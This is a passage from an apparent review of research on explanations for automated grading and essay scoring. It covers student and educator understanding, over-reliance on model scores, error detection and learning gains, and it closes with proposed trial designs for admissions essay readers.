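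In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng and colleagues (2019) had 199 people use different online interfaces to learn how an algorithm decided on applicants in a university admissions scenario, and tested what they understood. People understood the algorithm better when the interface showed its inner workings, or when they could change an applicant's details and watch the result. The interactive version helped more but took longer. Trust did not depend on the interface, or on how well people understood the algorithm.

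Participants' understanding improved without a change in trust, which is encouraging for anyone who wants applicants to understand a decision. However, the participants were not waiting for decisions on their own applications. An essay also has no short list of details to adjust, and a tool that let applicants rescore edited essays would make the scorer easy to game.

Students form theories about how a grader works even when nobody explains it to them. Hsu and colleagues surveyed 49 students and interviewed 22 in a programming course where an older autograder's marks counted towards the final grade. More than 75 per cent believed that it looked for keywords. They were partly right, because it added up weights for single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Only one interviewee realised that it compared answers with those of past students, and only one realised that it could deduct points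 for certain expressions. The researchers found that mistaken theories could lead students to write their answers less effectively.

Thirteen of the 22 interviewees based their theories of how the autograder worked on their experience with it, such as comparing their answers with the sample solutions it displayed. Some noticed that the solutions shared certain words and concluded that the autograder was searching for those words. Sample solutions can therefore mislead students about how the autograder works, even when they teach them something about the code.

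Orgill and colleagues tried to prevent this misunderstanding by telling students that their newer autograder considered the overall meaning of an answer, and let them retake the quiz to confirm that they had understood. But the control group never took the quiz, so the trial can't show how much the statement improved students' understanding.

### Can educators recognise a false explanation?

In their study of nine courses, Swamy and colleagues also interviewed 26 university educators. The first five interviews were pilots, so the results cover the other 21. The researchers described two courses to each educator, along with the models that predicted who would pass. For each course, the educator saw three unlabelled charts of the most important features and chose the one they trusted most. One chart came from LIME and one from SHAP. The researchers had falsified the third by turning signs of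 passing into signs of failing.

| Course | Chose SHAP | Chose LIME | Chose the false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The educators, who had experience teaching technical subjects, chose the deliberately false explanation 12 times out of 42, hardly better than the 14 expected from picking charts at random. The numbers are small, and nobody had established that the LIME and SHAP charts were faithful to the models either.

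Swamy and colleagues suggest that the educators trusted whichever explanation matched what they already believed about successful students. That would explain why only three of the 21 chose the same method for both courses. An instructor who judges explanations this way will tend to accept those that match her assumptions and reject those that reveal something unexpected about the model, such as a reliance on semicolons.

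Eighteen of the 21 educators could think of at least one way to improve a course after seeing a summary of the results, such as shortening videos or spreading problems more evenly over the weeks. These ideas may be good, but the study had no comparison group, and experienced teachers might have had them without any explanation. The suggestions also don't show that the changes would help.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong scores?

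An instructor who checks a model's scores needs explanations that look different when a score is wrong. *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that highlighted words do this. In the study, 20 people with teaching experience marked school students' short answers and annotated the words that mattered, producing 600 assessments of 60 answers. The annotations overlapped to some degree with the words that received the most attention in BERT-based scoring models, whether or not the person and the model agreed on the score.

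A model could highlight "osmosis" in a biology answer, as an instructor would, and still give the answer the wrong mark. If the instructor takes the sensible highlight as a sign that the mark is right, the explanation has made her less likely to catch the error.

A second experiment, a randomised trial with ten of the same people, tested whether the highlights made marking more accurate or faster. Zeng and colleagues concluded that highlighting could help, but that researchers still needed to find out how graders use it. Ten graders are too few to settle the question, and the trial did not test whether highlights help people notice a model's mistakes.

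Students don't always notice mistakes either, even when they have good information. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues studied an autograder for the same kind of programming question. Along with each mark, it showed sample solutions and a labelled diagram of the code. When it wrongly accepted an answer, many students skimmed or skipped this material. Students also seemed reluctant to admit an answer was wrong once the autograder had marked it right. Stronger students noticed these errors less often than weaker ones, perhaps because they were more confident.

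Hsu and colleagues studied an autograder that rejected 10 per cent of correct answers and accepted 15 per cent of wrong ones. Students were more suspicious of marks that went against them. They overestimated how often the autograder rejected correct answers, and many had never considered that it might accept wrong ones.

In *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams*, Azad, Chen and colleagues describe using a similar system in a midterm exam worth 10 per cent of the final grade. Students could compare their answers with the correct solutions as soon as the system graded them. Even so, according to Li and colleagues, students often appealed when their answers were wrong. Seeing the solution helps students contest a mark only if they can tell whether their own answer means the same thing.

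### Do explanations make people defer to the model?

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output that should have been rejected. It can happen even when the model's output comes with no explanation. Hsu and colleagues summarise a study by Grimes and Warschauer of essay-scoring software in middle schools, in which some teachers and students trusted the software too much to notice inaccurate scores.

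The clearest experiments on whether explanations make people rely too much on a model's advice come from outside education. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from the Law School Admission Test. A model about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, sometimes with an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. People did better with the model's help, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further.

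Being able to follow a model may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of flats using a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Similarly, an instructor using a scorecard could check the sum but overlook something unusual about the student.

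Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people learned, before using a system, why it might make errors. This explanation increased their trust in the system, possibly more than was warranted.

Reading admissions essays differs from all these tasks, so the size of any effect could differ too. But if an office, like Virginia Tech's, orders another reading when the human and model scores are far apart, showing readers the model's score and reasons first could prevent some of those extra readings. Suppose the model gives an essay a 5 and a reader would have given it an 8 without seeing the model's score. That three-point gap would trigger another reading. If the reader sees the model's score and reasons first and settles on a 7, the gap is two points and nobody else reads the essay. The office would record better agreement between its readers and the model,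 even though the check had become weaker.

An office can avoid this by showing the explanation only after the reader has entered her own score. She could then use the explanation to look for something she missed, and the office would still have her independent judgement.

### Do students write better or learn more?

Few of these studies tested whether students' work improved. *Automatic Feedback Generation for Short Answer Questions Using Answer Diagnostic Graphs* (Furuhashi, Funayama and colleagues, 2025) is one that did. About 40 Japanese high-school students answered two reading questions, then tried each again. For both questions, they received a model answer and an official explanation of it. For one question, each student also received personal feedback linking their answer to the marking criteria, such as a note that it left out a required element.

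Students liked the personal feedback. Their average rating for motivation to try again was 5.2 with it and 4.2 without it, and 32 of 35 found it easier to grasp the main point. But their answers did not clearly improve more:

| Average gain, out of 15 points | With personal feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 5.90 | 5.79 |
| Second question | 2.53 | 4.05 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, since the results for the first question are compatible with a gain or a loss of almost three points. Students in both conditions could also copy from the model answer, which may have hidden any difference in understanding. The researchers corrected the scores the feedback was based on beforehand, so the feedback would probably be less accurate in ordinary use.

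The students' opinions were also mixed. Twenty-two of the 35 found the text's logical structure easier to understand with only the official explanation, while eight preferred to have the personal feedback too. Some found the feedback too vague to show them what to change.

Orgill and colleagues gave students five questions before the activity and five similar ones afterwards. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups or between the two tests. This is weak evidence that explanations don't help, because the activity was short and the extra information was about the autograder, not how to read code.

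Feedback can help students even when many of them are not satisfied with it. Orgill and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which a GPT model graded mathematical proofs and chose from comments that people had written for each part of the rubric. Students who used the model scored 11 per cent better on their proofs than students who did not, but only about half of them were satisfied with it. The comparison group had no autograder at all, so the gain could have come from quick marks and extra practice as well as from the comments.

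Feedback based on explainable AI has a less promising record. In 2022, Hur and colleagues used explanations of a model to choose help for individual students. According to Swamy, Romano and colleagues, this took a lot of work to set up and led to limited learning gains compared with expert feedback.

Wrong marks can also hurt students' later work. Li and colleagues had students solve problems with the autograder and then solve slightly changed versions. Students whose wrong answers the autograder had accepted did worse on the later problems, largely because they had not noticed the error. Students whose correct answers it had rejected also did worse among those who took part through a survey, but not among those the researchers interviewed.

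The interviewees had to explain their thinking after each mark, which Li and colleagues suspect protected them. The researchers could not assign errors to students at random, so they used statistical adjustments to estimate these effects. An instructor could still easily try the idea by asking students to say why their answer is right or wrong before they move on.

### What should a trial measure instead of trust?

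More trust is useful only if the model deserves it. Suppose an instructor checks 100 scores, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and corrects every wrong score that she overrules. In this invented example, a persuasive explanation makes her accept nearly everything, while an informative one helps her tell right scores from wrong ones:

| | Wrong scores accepted | Right scores overruled | Total accepted | Errors left |
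|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 8 | 82 | 18 |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 | 1 | 97 | 19 |
| Informative explanation | 4 | 4 | 80 | 8 |

A researcher who measured only the acceptance rate for the model's scores would choose the persuasive explanation, even though it leaves the most errors. The informative explanation more than halves the errors but slightly reduces acceptance. A trial should therefore count accepted wrong scores and overruled correct scores separately, and record how long each check takes.

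To do this, researchers need to know which scores are wrong. One admissions reader's opinion is not enough, because Lira and colleagues found that officers often disagree about the same essay. A panel of trained readers could agree on scores for a set of essays, and the researchers could then pick some that the model had scored wrongly. Changing correct scores at random would be easier, but the model's explanations would no longer match the scores.

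The researchers could then randomly assign readers to see the model's score alone, the score with its explanation, or the score with a placebo explanation taken from another essay that got the same score. If readers caught as many errors with the placebo as with the real explanation, the content of the real explanation would not be what helped them. Comparing these groups with readers who scored essays without seeing the model's output would show whether the model helped at all.

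Such a trial would need about 170 wrong scores in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of wrong scores that readers catch. It would need more if each reader judged several essays, because decisions by the same reader tend to be similar.

Explanations for applicants and students need different tests. Researchers could ask an applicant to predict how an edit would change her score. They could also give her a file in which the upload had cut off her last paragraph, and see whether she notices and appeals. To test whether explanations help students improve, researchers could compare students who received explanations with students who received only a score, using their next piece of writing, on a new topic and without the model's help. Teachers should mark this writing without knowing which students received explanations.
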